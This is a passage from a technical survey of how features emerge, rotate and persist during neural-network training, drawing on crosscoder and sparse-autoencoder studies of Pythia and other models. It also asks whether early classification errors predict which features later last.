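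Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. They counted a feature as reappearing if another autoencoder had a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other autoencoders. This does not contradict the 30%, because GPT-2 is a different model and the feature set was smaller (16,384). Most features reappeared either nearly always or almost never. Those that almost never reappeared responded mainly to rare surface patterns such as word fragments. Masking them harmed the model's predictions less than masking a quarter as many of the reliable ones. Yet as a group, the unreliable features spanned much the same subspace in every autoencoder. A feature may therefore lack a match only because two autoencoders represent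 the same subspace with different axes.

### One code and a decoder for each checkpoint

The crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced in 2024, makes it unnecessary to match features afterwards. It takes in the activations of all the checkpoints for the same piece of text and produces a single code. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then rebuilds that checkpoint's activation. If $a^\theta(x)$ is the activation at checkpoint $\theta$ for input $x$, then

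$$f(x)=\sigma\Big(\sum_\theta W^\theta_{\text{enc}}a^\theta(x)+b_{\text{enc}}\Big),\qquad \hat a^\theta(x)=W^\theta_{\text{dec}}f(x)+b^\theta_{\text{dec}}.$$

A feature's code value $f_i(x)$ is common to all the checkpoints, while its decoder vector can have a different direction and length at each one. The loss is

$$\mathcal L(x)=\sum_\theta\lVert a^\theta(x)-\hat a^\theta(x)\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_\theta\sum_i\Omega\big(f_i(x)\,\lVert W^\theta_{\text{dec},i}\rVert\big).$$

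The first term rewards accurate reconstruction and the second rewards sparsity. The simplest sparsity penalty is L1, where $\Omega(u)=u$. The penalty includes the decoder norm because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the code values tiny and the decoder vectors huge. If a feature doesn't improve the reconstruction at some checkpoint, the decoder norm that minimizes the loss there is zero. Researchers therefore use the norm to measure how strongly the feature is present.

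Suppose a crosscoder covers checkpoints at steps 500, 1,000, 1,500 and 2,000, and its whisker feature has decoder norms of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0. For a picture with a code value of 2, the feature contributes vectors of length 0, 0.2, 1.8 and 2.0 to the four reconstructions, and its total L1 penalty is $2\lambda(0+0.1+0.9+1.0)=4\lambda$. If the feature counts as present when its norm is above 0.3, it appeared between steps 1,000 and 1,500, and any other threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 would give the same answer. The norm rises eight times as much in that interval as in the one before or after it. However, the norm doesn't measure direction, so it would remain 1 if the decoder vector turned from (1, 0) to (0, 1).

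### Features that form around step 1,000

In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) trained crosscoders on the middle layers of two Pythia models, with 160 million and 6.9 billion parameters. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. The last was at step 143,000. The largest crosscoder had 98,304 features.

Some features, mostly ones that respond to particular tokens, already exist in the untrained network. They weaken abruptly and recover around step 128, then slowly fade. Most of the others begin to form around step 1,000 and reach full strength at widely varying times. Some of these strengthen steeply and others gradually, so the layer does not acquire its features all at once.

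Features usually last once they have formed. Ge and colleagues define a feature's lifetime as the share of checkpoints at which its decoder norm exceeds 0.3, and for most emergent features this was above 60%. That is close to the maximum for a feature that formed at step 1,000, which is 66% because 21 of the 32 checkpoints are from that step or later. The maximum for a feature that formed at step 47,000 is only 25%, because eight checkpoints remain, so a short lifetime can mean that a feature formed late rather than that it disappeared.

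Ge and colleagues also report that most features turn sharply around step 1,000, to directions nearly at right angles to their earlier ones, and rotate more slowly after that. The sharp turn is hard to interpret because the emergent features barely exist before step 1,000. The crosscoder's design leaves even inactive features with a small decoder norm, and the direction of such a small vector may mean little. Part of the apparent turn could just be the features' first appearance. The slower rotation afterwards doesn't have this problem. Using a linked series of autoencoders, *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) similarly found that directions kept drifting after the features had acquired their meaning and settled only late in training.

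Simple features tend to come first. In the larger model, features that respond to the preceding token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000. Induction features, which help the model continue a repeated sequence, appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000. Ge and colleagues had a language model rate the complexity of 100 randomly chosen features from 1 to 5. The correlation between a feature's complexity rating and the time of its peak strength was 0.31, so a linear fit accounts for only about 10% of the variation.

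### From features to task performance

Ge and colleagues estimated how much each feature contributed to the smaller model's performance on three tasks. One task was to choose the right verb form in sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are". Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features marking the end of the phrase "near the desk" appeared later. The researchers then removed either the highest-scoring features or all the others. At checkpoints throughout training, removing a few tens of features was usually enough to disrupt performance, and keeping only a few tens was usually enough to restore it. The exception was a task in which the model had to work out which of two named people receives something. Removing the top features harmed performance on this task, but keeping only those features did not restore it.

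These interventions show that the model uses the features at a given checkpoint. They don't show that forming a feature improved performance, because they didn't prevent the feature from forming while training continued. Chen and colleagues ran that kind of experiment on BERT by suppressing an attention pattern throughout training.

Ge and colleagues propose that training has two phases. In the first, statistical learning, the model mainly learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. In the second, feature learning, it forms the sparse features that the crosscoder finds. Their first piece of evidence is that the model's predictions quickly come to match the frequencies of tokens and pairs, while the loss approaches the lowest value possible using those frequencies alone.

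The second is a measure of how much room each feature has to itself:

$$D_i=\frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j(\hat W_i\cdot W_j)^2},$$

where $W_i$ is the feature's decoder vector at one checkpoint and $\hat W_i$ is the same vector scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all the others scores 1, and two features with identical vectors score ½ each. The total over all features fell and then rose around the turning point, eventually reaching about 70% of the layer's dimensions in the smaller model. Ge and colleagues take this to mean that the early features are squeezed together to make room for new ones.

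Both observations fit the proposal, but they don't establish a sharp boundary. A crosscoder can find only sparse features, so it would tend to miss whatever the model uses to track common tokens and pairs. This may partly explain why it finds no new features before step 1,000. Ge and colleagues say only that training can be "roughly divided" in this way.

### Checkpoints chosen around a jump

In the same month, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, applied crosscoders to two or three checkpoints at a time. They studied Pythia-1B, OLMo and the multilingual BLOOM, three open models of about the same size. To choose the checkpoints, they plotted accuracy on subject-verb agreement alongside the similarity of middle-layer activations. In Pythia-1B, accuracy rose from about 50% (chance level) to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, and the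 activations also changed markedly. They chose the checkpoints at 128 million, 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens.

A decoder norm shows that a feature is present but not that the task depends on it, so Bayazit and colleagues measured each feature's indirect effect. They start from the model's preference for the wrong verb form,

$$m(x)=\ln p(\text{wrong}\mid x)-\ln p(\text{correct}\mid x),$$

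and the indirect effect (IE) is the change in $m$ when the feature is set to zero. Suppose the model gives "are" a probability of 0.8 and "is" 0.1 after "The teachers near the desk", and that without a plural-noun feature these become 0.5 and 0.4. Then $m$ rises from −2.08 to −0.22, so the feature's indirect effect is 1.86. In practice, the researchers approximate this with gradients, which is much faster than removing thousands of features one at a time. Their relative indirect effect, RelIE, compares checkpoints:

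$$\mathrm{RelIE}_c=\frac{|\mathrm{IE}_c|}{\sum_{c'}|\mathrm{IE}_{c'}|}.$$

If the plural-noun feature had effects of 0, 0.62 and 1.86 at three checkpoints, its scores would be 0, 0.25 and 0.75. Taking absolute values discards the sign of each effect, so a feature that helps at one checkpoint and does equal harm at the next scores 0.5 at both, just like one that helps equally at both.

To check RelIE, Bayazit and colleagues removed the ten most important features for each task one by one and compared the damage at different checkpoints. In Pythia, the rank correlation between this comparison and RelIE averaged 0.95, against 0.79 for a similar ratio of decoder norms. The test favours RelIE somewhat, because they had picked features with large indirect effects on the same task. It still shows that decoder norms can be a poor guide to how much a model uses a feature. For one sentence type, the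 correlation between the damage comparison and the norm ratio was only 0.32 between 128 million and 1 billion tokens.

At 1 billion tokens, many of the important features in Pythia responded to specific word pieces, such as "-ans" or "-ists", or to single words such as "woman". By 4 billion tokens, the model also used broader features, such as one for plural nouns for people. Features for prepositions and for nouns formed from verbs became important between 4 billion and 286 billion tokens, although accuracy hardly changed. In BLOOM, many early features were specific to one language, while later ones were more often shared by several. Languages written in Latin script shared the most features, and most of the features Hindi shared with other languages were for punctuation or brackets.

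The researchers labelled the features themselves, without seeing the RelIE scores, and acknowledge that this involves judgement. The crosscoder also misses part of what the final model uses. Replacing Pythia's final activations with the three-checkpoint crosscoder's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.54 nats.

Bayazit and colleagues chose checkpoints where change was already visible, so their method can show which features differ across the change but provides little independent evidence about when it happened. A feature missing at 1 billion tokens and present at 4 billion could have formed at any point between them, gradually or suddenly. The study also doesn't show that features form faster during the jump in accuracy than during the plateau. The interval from 4 billion to 286 billion tokens is 94 times as long as the one from 1 billion to 4 billion, so new features would probably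 appear there even if they formed much more slowly. A fair comparison would use two checkpoints 3 billion tokens apart on the plateau.

The timing agrees with the other crosscoder study. Pythia trains on about 2 million tokens per step, so accuracy rises from roughly step 64 to step 2,000, and Ge's turning point at step 1,000 falls within that range. The two studies used different sizes of Pythia, but models in this family share their training data and much of their training recipe, so the agreement is weak evidence that models outside this family would change at the same step.

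### Applying the final checkpoint's features to earlier ones

Another approach is to train one autoencoder on the last checkpoint and run earlier activations through it. *The Birth of Knowledge* (Sawmya, Adler and Shavit, 2025) did this for 25 checkpoints of Pythia-12B. The inputs were about 26,000 exam questions on subjects such as physics, law and history. The autoencoder had 512 features but allowed only one to be active for each question. A language model named each feature and then tested the name on ten questions. The researchers kept features that scored above 0.9 on a measure combining precision and recall, a threshold that allows at most one false alarm among the ten.

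They then counted what share of these concepts were active at each checkpoint. Fewer than 3% were active during the first 1,000 steps. The share rose by 17.5 percentage points between steps 10,000 and 20,000, fell by 31.8 points by step 30,000, and rose by 55.9 points by step 40,000. It passed 99% by the end of training. Concepts from mathematics and physics appeared early, while none from history and biology were active until about step 10,000.

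This method shows when activations begin to resemble the final ones, which may be well after the model first represents a concept. A model could represent biology at step 5,000 along a direction that later rotates, and the final autoencoder would miss it. Both Ge's results and the linked autoencoder series suggest that directions do rotate. Allowing only one active feature per question makes the problem worse, because a general shift in the activations could make the same few features the active ones on nearly every question. Sawmya and colleagues suggest that the dip after step 20,000 reflects a reorganisation of features or a temporary loss of training efficiency. A general shift in the activations is a third possible explanation, and fitting a new autoencoder at step 30,000 could help distinguish the three.

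Reconstruction error can partly show whether an old autoencoder still fits a later checkpoint. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied a fixed autoencoder throughout a later stage of training, in which a model learns from rewards. The overlap between each checkpoint's active features and the starting model's (shared features divided by all features in either set) fell smoothly from 1.0 to 0.716. The unexplained share of variance rose only from 0.521 to 0.539, so the autoencoder fitted the later checkpoints nearly as well as the first. But it left more than half the variance unexplained from the start, and features in that part could have changed unnoticed.

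### False appearances and disappearances

Crosscoders can also report that a feature is absent when it is merely weak. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trace this to the L1 penalty. Suppose a feature should contribute a vector of length $c$ at some checkpoint, and that its code value is 1 and no other feature overlaps with it. The crosscoder chooses the decoder norm $u$ that minimises $(c-u)^2+\lambda u$, which gives

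$$u=\max(c-\lambda/2,\,0).$$

With $\lambda=0.4$, true strengths of 0.15, 0.3, 1.1 and 1.2 produce decoder norms of 0, 0.1, 0.9 and 1.0, which are the norms of the whisker feature. The feature could therefore have been present at step 500 even though its norm there was zero. Minder and colleagues call this reduction of the norm to zero "complete shrinkage".

The second artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents one concept with different features in different models. A single feature with code value 1 and a decoder norm of 1 in both models adds $2\lambda$ to the L1 penalty. Two features that each represent the concept in one model add $\lambda+\lambda$, the same total. A concept that never changed can then look as though one feature disappeared and another took its place.

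Minder and colleagues test for both problems with latent scaling. They take a feature's direction from the model where it is strong, find the multiple of it that best fits each model's activations, and divide the other model's multiple by the first model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature really is missing from the other model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They detect shrinkage by applying the same calculation to the crosscoder's reconstruction error, and decoupling by applying it to the reconstruction.

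One study compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, with its chat version. An L1 crosscoder assigned 3,176 features to the chat model alone, but most of them failed a test of whether they were specific to it. Switching to BatchTopK, a sparsity rule that keeps only the strongest activations in each batch and doesn't penalise decoder norms, largely solved the problem. The study then ranked the BatchTopK features by how clearly they were assigned to the chat model. Adding the top half to the base model's activations closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions near the start of a reply, against 6% for the bottom half.

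That comparison involved two versions of a trained model, and comparing checkpoints from early training may be harder. Latent scaling assumes that a feature has the same direction in both models, so a feature that has only rotated could be mistaken for an absent one. Bayazit and colleagues used an L1 crosscoder, and RelIE doesn't avoid the problem, because a feature whose decoder norm has shrunk to zero at a checkpoint also has no measured effect there.

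Ge and colleagues used a penalty that levels off for strong activations, which should reduce shrinkage for strong features but not for weak ones. They also trained linear probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a feature was active. If a probe succeeded at a checkpoint where the feature's decoder norm was near zero, that would show the feature was present despite the low norm. Across features, the average correlation between probe error and decoder norm was −0.87, so the norms were usually a good guide to whether a feature was present.

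The researchers did find another kind of false disappearance. Three features in the largest crosscoder all responded to long repeated passages, but each appeared abruptly, lasted for its own period of training, and then abruptly disappeared. When the researchers searched for decoder vectors with a similar direction, they found almost exactly one at each checkpoint after step 2,000. The crosscoder had split one lasting feature into several short-lived ones. Such splitting was rare and mostly affected frequently active features, but it increased with the size of the crosscoder. The same search found three separate features in a crosscoder with 6,144 features and eight in one with 98,304.

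### When to call a feature stable

A feature is stable within a run if, once formed, it can be matched at every later checkpoint. With a crosscoder, the feature's decoder norm must first stay above a threshold at all those checkpoints, and the result should hold for a range of thresholds. A feature's total lifetime is not enough, because it does not show whether the feature vanished and returned. The run must also include several checkpoints after the feature forms, because otherwise one that forms just before the end of training would automatically count as stable.

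Researchers should check a feature's direction separately, comparing its direction at each checkpoint with that at the neighbouring checkpoint and at the one where the feature formed. A cosine similarity of 0.95 between neighbouring checkpoints corresponds to a turn of about 18 degrees, and five such turns in the same plane add up to a right angle. If a feature passes only the first comparison, it is continuous but its direction has not stayed fixed.

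A feature tracked across checkpoints should respond to the same property at each one. A crosscoder can't establish this because it computes one shared set of feature activations for all checkpoints, but probes on each checkpoint can test it. Before concluding that a feature has disappeared, researchers should also rule out shrinkage and check whether another feature has taken over its direction. Retraining the crosscoder with other seeds and sizes shows whether the result depends on the particular crosscoder used. To test whether the network still uses the feature, researchers need to remove it at each checkpoint and measure the effect.

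There is much less evidence about whether individual features recur across training runs. Gerasimov and colleagues trained all 96 of their autoencoders on the same GPT-2 model, and Bayazit and colleagues used three seeds for each crosscoder but did not vary the seed of the language model. Pythia-1B and OLMo both moved from features for specific tokens towards grammatical ones, but this is a similarity in kinds of features, not individual features, and the models differ in data and design as well as in their random starting weights. A direct test would be to train the same model from several seeds, fit one crosscoder to all the runs, and compare subspaces as well as single features, because two networks, like two autoencoders, might divide the same information along different axes.

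## Whether early errors predict which features last

Training the same network from several random seeds and matching features across the runs would show which features recur, and could also show whether early errors predict them. If they do, a network that confuses cats and dogs unusually often early in training should later form a lasting feature that separates the two. To test this, researchers would have to measure early confusion for every pair of classes and then look for a stable feature that separates each pair. They would need to control for how similar the two classes' images are and for how much the finished network still confuses them. The predictions would also have to hold in runs that weren't used to develop them. A limited literature search found no study that does all of this, so the evidence has to come from studies that cover parts of it.

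### Similar pictures as a common cause

Cats look like dogs, so a network confuses them early in training. Because they look alike, a network that eventually tells them apart also needs features for details such as the shape of the muzzle. Similarity could therefore produce both the early error and the late feature, and the two would be correlated across pairs of classes even if neither affected the other.

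Suppose similarity correlates at 0.8 with early confusion and at 0.7 with the strength of the later feature. Early confusion and feature strength will then correlate at $0.8\times0.7=0.56$ without any other link between them. The usual remedy is a partial correlation,

$$r_{EF\cdot S}=\frac{r_{EF}-r_{ES}\,r_{FS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ES}^2)(1-r_{FS}^2)}},$$

where $E$ is early confusion, $F$ is feature strength and $S$ is similarity. In this example it gives zero, as it should. But nobody can measure exactly the similarity that matters to a network. If the available measure correlates at only 0.8 with the real thing, its correlations with $E$ and $F$ drop to 0.64 and 0.56, and the formula gives 0.32. A study could report that figure as a moderate effect after controlling for similarity, although there is no effect at all.

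Comparing runs avoids the problem, because every run uses the same pictures. The invented four-class network mislabels 39% of cats and dogs as the other animal at epoch 2. If 39% is the average over all runs and one run reaches 45%, that run scores +6 points. We can then check whether runs with positive scores also differ from the others in their later cat–dog features. Under the linear theory they would not, since runs with small starting weights make nearly the same early errors. Real networks vary more. In GRAPHIC, for example, the over-predicted classes changed between the two data orders.

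### Measuring the errors and the features

If confusion is measured too early, the errors those over-predicted classes cause can look like confusion between related classes. Subtracting the confusion expected from each class's totals, as modularity does, removes much of this effect.

The outcome measure also needs to vary between runs. A network that labels 90% of cats and dogs correctly must have some feature that separates them, so recording only whether such a feature exists would give the same result in nearly every run. It would be more informative to record when the feature forms, how strongly it distinguishes the two classes, and how much removing it increases confusion between them.

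Final confusion is the hardest variable to control for. If a study doesn't control for it, early errors might predict features only because some runs confuse cats and dogs more throughout training. The final confusion matrix would then be just as informative. But controlling for final confusion can create a false correlation. Suppose that final confusion depends on how badly a run began and how strong its separating feature became, and that these two are unrelated. Among runs with the same final confusion, those that began badly must have stronger features, or they would have ended up worse. Early confusion and feature strength are then correlated within this group, although they aren't across all runs. A sound study would report the result with and without the control.

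The last requirement is to build the forecasting rule on some runs, say 30, and apply it unchanged to 10 new ones. The rule should beat a baseline that predicts each pair's average outcome in the first 30 runs, because that average already reflects what the images and the architecture determine. CIFAR-100 has 4,950 pairs of classes, so 40 runs would yield 198,000 values, but these are far from independent because many come from the same network or involve the same class. Thousands of values from only one or two runs would therefore prove little.

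### Yang's mixture-model probe

Several of these elements also appear in *Feature Lottery?* (Yang, 2026), which studies how early one can tell which features of a language model will become interpretable. (This is a different Yang from the one who merged the cat and ship classes to study neural collapse.) Its theory uses a Gaussian mixture model, which describes a layer's activations as a set of round clouds. Each cloud has a centre, called a prototype, and all the clouds share a precision $\beta$, which is one divided by a cloud's variance. The probe learns from the activations but sends no gradient back to the network, so it doesn't affect the network's training.

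At low precision the clouds are so wide that one position suits them all, and every prototype sits at the average activation. Suppose two prototypes move a small distance $\varepsilon$ to either side of the average, along a direction in which the activations have variance $\sigma^2$. From Yang's equations, the probe's average loss changes by about

$$\Delta L\approx\frac{\beta\varepsilon^2}{2}\,(1-\beta\sigma^2).$$

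If $\beta\sigma^2$ is below 1, the loss rises and training pushes the prototypes back together. If it is above 1, the loss falls and they move further apart. The direction with the largest variance reaches this point first, so the critical precision is

$$\beta_c=\frac{1}{\lambda_{\max}},$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest variance of the representation along any direction. Direct calculation on artificial data put the change within four decimal places of this value.

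Suppose that in the four-class network, animals are at +2 and vehicles at −2 along one direction, while cat and car are at +0.5 and dog and van at −0.5 along another. The variances along these directions are 4 and 0.25. The prototypes separate animals from vehicles once the precision passes 0.25. Each group then has its own critical precision, which depends on the variance within it, and cat separates from dog only at a precision of 4. Yang observed two successive splits of this kind in artificial data made of four groups with two subgroups each.

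Again, broad splits come before fine ones, and larger variance comes before smaller. But these splits happen in the probe and reflect structure already in the network's activations, so they don't explain how the network came to separate animals from vehicles.

The paper's closest evidence on class confusion comes from a small MNIST experiment with a network trained without labels. The digits 3, 5, 8 and 9 formed a single group in the network's representation. Yang did not track the features that might later have separated these digits.

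### A long delay after the crossing

Yang proposes the ratio $\beta/\beta_c$ as a label-free indicator of a network's state. When the ratio passes 1, the state with all prototypes together becomes unstable, but it can persist for a long time, so visible structure may appear much later.

The longest delays came from grokking in small transformers that learned addition with remainders. In all 15 runs in the main comparison, the ratio passed 1 between steps 34 and 60. Weight decay steadily shrinks the weights. Test accuracy took an average of 8,900 steps to pass 50% with a weight decay of 1.0, and 147,167 steps with a weight decay of 0.1. The three runs without weight decay did not generalise within their 50,000 steps.

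Yang concludes that the crossing makes a network eligible to generalise. But the runs that failed crossed as early as those that succeeded, and their ratio rose even higher, so the crossing doesn't distinguish between them. Yang uses a run's weight decay to forecast when it will generalise, through a curve fitted to the same runs. The crossing time may also depend on the probe's starting precision, which was about 0.08 in every experiment and was chosen to lie below the critical value. Varying the number of prototypes from 2 to 50 didn't change the crossing step, but that doesn't test the effect of the starting precision.

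Other networks show no crossing. An untrained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 is already well above the critical point, and so is the middle layer of Pythia-160M when the probe is attached directly. The ratio still changes during training in these cases, but the crossing cannot be used to date anything that happens then.

Such later changes may still carry information. Yang trained networks on CIFAR-10 with DINO, a method that needs no labels, and disabled one of its safeguards in one run. The ratio diverged from the normal run's at epoch 2, but the accuracy of clustering the pictures diverged only at epoch 10. In another run, with much smaller batches, the ratio also diverged at epoch 2. The first run finished at about 25% accuracy and the second at about 70%, against 55% for the normal run, so the early divergence did not indicate whether a run would end up better or worse than the normal one. Yang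 ran each condition only once and chose the thresholds afterwards.

### Predicting the purity of autoencoder features

Yang's main forecasting result concerns a sparse autoencoder with 2,048 features, trained for 20,000 steps on the layer 6 activations of a frozen Pythia-160M. At each of about 55 checkpoints, Yang ran the same 50,000 tokens of Wikipedia text through the autoencoder, with every token tagged by part of speech.

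A feature's purity is the share of the 100 tokens that activate it most that carry its most common tag. If 82 of the 100 are nouns, purity is 0.82. A hundred tokens drawn at random would score about 0.22, because nouns alone make up 21% of the text. Yang then correlated the features' ranking by purity at each checkpoint with their ranking at the end:

| Training step | Share of training | Rank correlation with final purity |
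|---|---|---|
| 46 | 0.2% | 0.03 |
| 261 | 1.3% | 0.16 |
| 464 | 2.3% | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 5% | 0.41 |
| 2,154 | 11% | 0.49 |
| 10,000 | 50% | 0.88 |

Averaged over three seeds, the top tenth of features at step 1,000 finished with a purity of 0.82 and the bottom tenth with 0.47, which is still more than twice the chance level. Chance is a weak baseline, however, because the average active feature also finishes well above it. That average was 0.58 in the one seed for which Yang reports it, so choosing the top tenth instead of choosing active features at random gains a little over 0.2 in purity.

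The abstract states that "a feature's eventual interpretability is determined very early on", which is too strong for a rank correlation of 0.41. A linear fit on the early ranks accounts for about 17% of the variation in final ranks. The body of the paper claims only that early ranking is a useful predictor.

The correlation held up under several checks. It ranged from 0.26 to 0.41 for autoencoders with 256 to 8,192 features, and it also appeared with a different sparsity rule. Features that respond to one very common word, such as "the", might produce the correlation by having high purity from the start and keeping it, so Yang divided the features into five groups by how common their tokens were. The correlation was between 0.37 and 0.51 in every group. However, how concentrated a feature's activity was at step 1,000 did not predict higher purity later.

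Yang matched features by their position in the autoencoder, comparing feature 12 at step 1,000 with feature 12 at the end. When Yang instead paired features that responded to similar tokens, the correlation between their purities was already about 0.30 at step 46, when there should have been almost nothing to predict. Purity depends on which tokens activate a feature, so pairing features by their tokens partly guarantees that their purities will agree. Features in separately trained networks have no shared positions, so a test across runs would have to match them by similarity and measure how much of the correlation comes from the matching itself.

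### What the purity result leaves open

A feature's purity can stay high while the part of speech it favours changes. A feature that favoured nouns at step 1,000 and verbs at step 20,000 would count as a success if it was pure both times. The result is therefore better evidence of how selective a feature will be than of what it will respond to.

It also gives the theory limited support. In a simulation of the theory's equations, the units' early directions correlated at 0.95 with their final ones, but for real autoencoders the theory predicts only a positive correlation. Most gradual processes would produce one too. For example, a child's height at five correlates with adult height, although growth involves no bifurcation. The steep rise from step 261 is more distinctive, because it coincides with a peak in the spread of activations within each part of speech relative to the distances between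 parts of speech. Yang uses that peak to mark the onset of the split.

Some of the outcome may even be set before training. Yang paired the features' directions at the start with those at the end and found an average cosine similarity of 0.895, which the paper attributes partly to the large number of candidates. Random directions in 768 dimensions are almost at right angles, so even the best match among 2,048 would typically have a similarity of only about 0.12. If the autoencoder started from random directions, 0.895 implies that they turned by less than 30 degrees on average. What a feature responds to also depends on the encoder, which may be why purity at step 46 predicted nothing. The random start could still have decided much of the result, and the next thousand steps could have only made it measurable.

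Most importantly for the claim about early errors, the language model had finished training before the autoencoder began. The model's activations already distinguished parts of speech, and "5% of training" refers only to the autoencoder's training. The experiment therefore can't show when the model's own features formed or whether anything early in its training predicted them. The predictor also doesn't involve errors. A feature's early purity helps to predict its late purity, but confusion between classes is a property of the whole network and would have to predict something about features that may not exist yet.

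### Class-selective neurons that fade

In an image classifier, some features that matter early don't last. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed ResNet-50 as it learned ImageNet. They scored each neuron, meaning a channel in one of the network's convolutional layers, with a selectivity index:

$$SI=\frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{\text{rest}}},$$

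where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation for the class that activates it most and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average for all other classes. A neuron that averages 3 for one class and 1 for the rest scores 0.5.

Average selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch in all four of the network's main blocks. It then fell in the first three blocks over the next three to five epochs and slowly approached a lower level, but it stayed high in the last block, which feeds the output.

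Class-selective neurons contributed to the network's accuracy early in training. Ranadive and colleagues set neurons to zero one after another, starting with the most selective, and repeated this at different epochs. In the first and third blocks, accuracy fell more in the early epochs than later, and the trend was less clear in the second block. Removing random neurons reduced accuracy even more in these three blocks at every epoch, so the most selective neurons there were never the most important, even when selectivity peaked.

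The researchers also added a penalty on selectivity in the early and middle blocks. Networks trained with the penalty from the start ended up significantly less accurate, while those that received it from epoch 5 reached close to normal accuracy. This result held over five seeds and is evidence that the early rise in selectivity helps training. But selectivity in those blocks had already fallen by epoch 5, so the late penalty had less to suppress. The paper does not establish how the early neurons help.

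In the first epochs, CKA between early and late layers was high, which Ranadive and colleagues interpret as a sign that the network was behaving almost linearly. One suggestion is that late layers could therefore reuse crude class signals from early layers through skip connections. Once the layers began to do different work, the early layers would no longer have had to carry those signals.

If so, the early errors partly reflect features that will soon disappear from those layers, so they would be a poor guide to which features last. The study doesn't settle this because it reports averages over neurons. A fall in the average could mean that selective neurons changed what they respond to, or that each became slightly less selective.

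A selective neuron need not separate related classes either. On ImageNet, a neuron that responds equally to a hundred animal classes and to nothing else has $\mu_{\text{rest}}=99/999\approx0.10$ when $\mu_{\max}=1$. Its selectivity score is a high 0.82, yet its response does not distinguish any two of those animals. Selectivity can therefore rise early while related classes are still confused, and neither measurement shows which pairs will later acquire a feature of their own.

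### A race between neurons

Chance at the start of training can also affect which neurons come to matter. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, analysed this in networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and two output classes. Each neuron has a target direction that depends on the data. Early in training, the target direction of a neuron that supports the first class is the sum of the first-class pictures that activate it minus the sum of the second-class pictures that activate it.

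Neurons far from their target mostly turn towards it, while neurons close to it mostly grow. Let $a$ be the length of a neuron's incoming weights multiplied by the length of its outgoing weights, and let $\delta$ be the angle between its incoming weights and the target. Before the loss starts to drop,

$$a(t)\propto e^{\,g\,t\cos\delta},$$

where $g$ depends on the learning rate and on the strength of the signal in the data. If two neurons share a target and start with equal $a$, but have cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, then by the time $gt=10$ the better-aligned one is $e^3\approx20$ times as strong. The winners then reduce the errors on their part of the task. Because those errors drive the growth of every neuron in the group, the others slow down before they can catch up.

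Pinson tested this on a task made from CIFAR-10, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other. The network had 250 hidden neurons and 200 training pictures. With very small starting weights, a neuron's alignment at the start already largely predicted its final strength, and its alignment at step 500, before the loss fell, predicted it very well. With starting weights of a more usual size, or with 2,000 pictures, the exponential pattern was less clear, but alignment still helped predict final strength.

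Such forecasts have limits even in this simple network. Groups of neurons with different targets develop at different speeds, so a neuron that looks weak at step 500 may belong to a group that has barely begun to develop. The targets also change once the loss falls, because the images the network still gets wrong then have more influence on training. A neuron poorly suited to its original target may therefore fit the new one.

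The race determines which neuron carries a feature, but what the feature is depends largely on the data. Two runs could have entirely different winning neurons pointing in the same directions, and make the same mistakes throughout training. A confusion matrix would not show which neurons won, but this doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know which distinctions the network learns. It may matter in harder tasks, where there are more target directions and fewer neurons competing for each. A run might then have no well-placed neuron for some fine distinction, and learn it late or in a different way. Early errors might be a sign of such differences between runs, but a task with two mixed classes can't test this.

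### When small changes stop mattering

Early errors can predict a run's features only if the run's course is already partly settled when the errors occur. One way to test this is to disturb the run slightly. In *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of networks on CIFAR-10 with identical starting weights and identical batches. At some step they added a perturbation of size $10^{-7}$ to one network's weights, then continued training both.

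They compared the pair in two ways. The disagreement rate is the share of test pictures to which the networks give different labels. The loss barrier measures what happens when one blends their weights:

$$B=\max_{\alpha}\,L\big(\alpha\theta+(1-\alpha)\theta'\big)-\tfrac12\big(L(\theta)+L(\theta')\big).$$

If each network has a test loss of 0.3 and the worst blend has a loss of 1.5, the barrier is 1.2. A barrier near zero means the networks lie in the same valley of the loss.

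For VGG-16, a 16-layer convolutional network, a perturbation before about step 2,500 led to a large barrier and many disagreements later, while one after that had little effect. For the smaller ResNet-20, the change came between steps 100 and 500. At a batch size of 128, which is common for CIFAR-10, step 2,500 falls in the seventh of 160 epochs and step 500 in the second.

A second measurement on undisturbed runs supports the same division. Zhou and colleagues tracked the neural tangent kernel, a table of how a training step on one picture would change the network's output for another. The kernel changed direction a great deal early in training. Afterwards it kept changing, but only within a narrow range of directions, which they call the cone effect. The network therefore still learns in the second phase, but in a more constrained way.

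These results fit older findings. Zhou and colleagues recount that Frankle and others, in experiments published in 2020, trained a network for a while, then made two copies and continued training them on different random batches. The copies ended up in different valleys if they were made early, but stayed in the same one if they were made later. Work on critical learning periods, which Achille and colleagues began in 2018, found that a spell of poor-quality data early in training did permanent damage, whereas the network could recover from the same data later. Ranadive and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Golatkar and colleagues, which found that some forms of regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) had little effect if introduced only after the early phase, and that removing them at that point did little harm.

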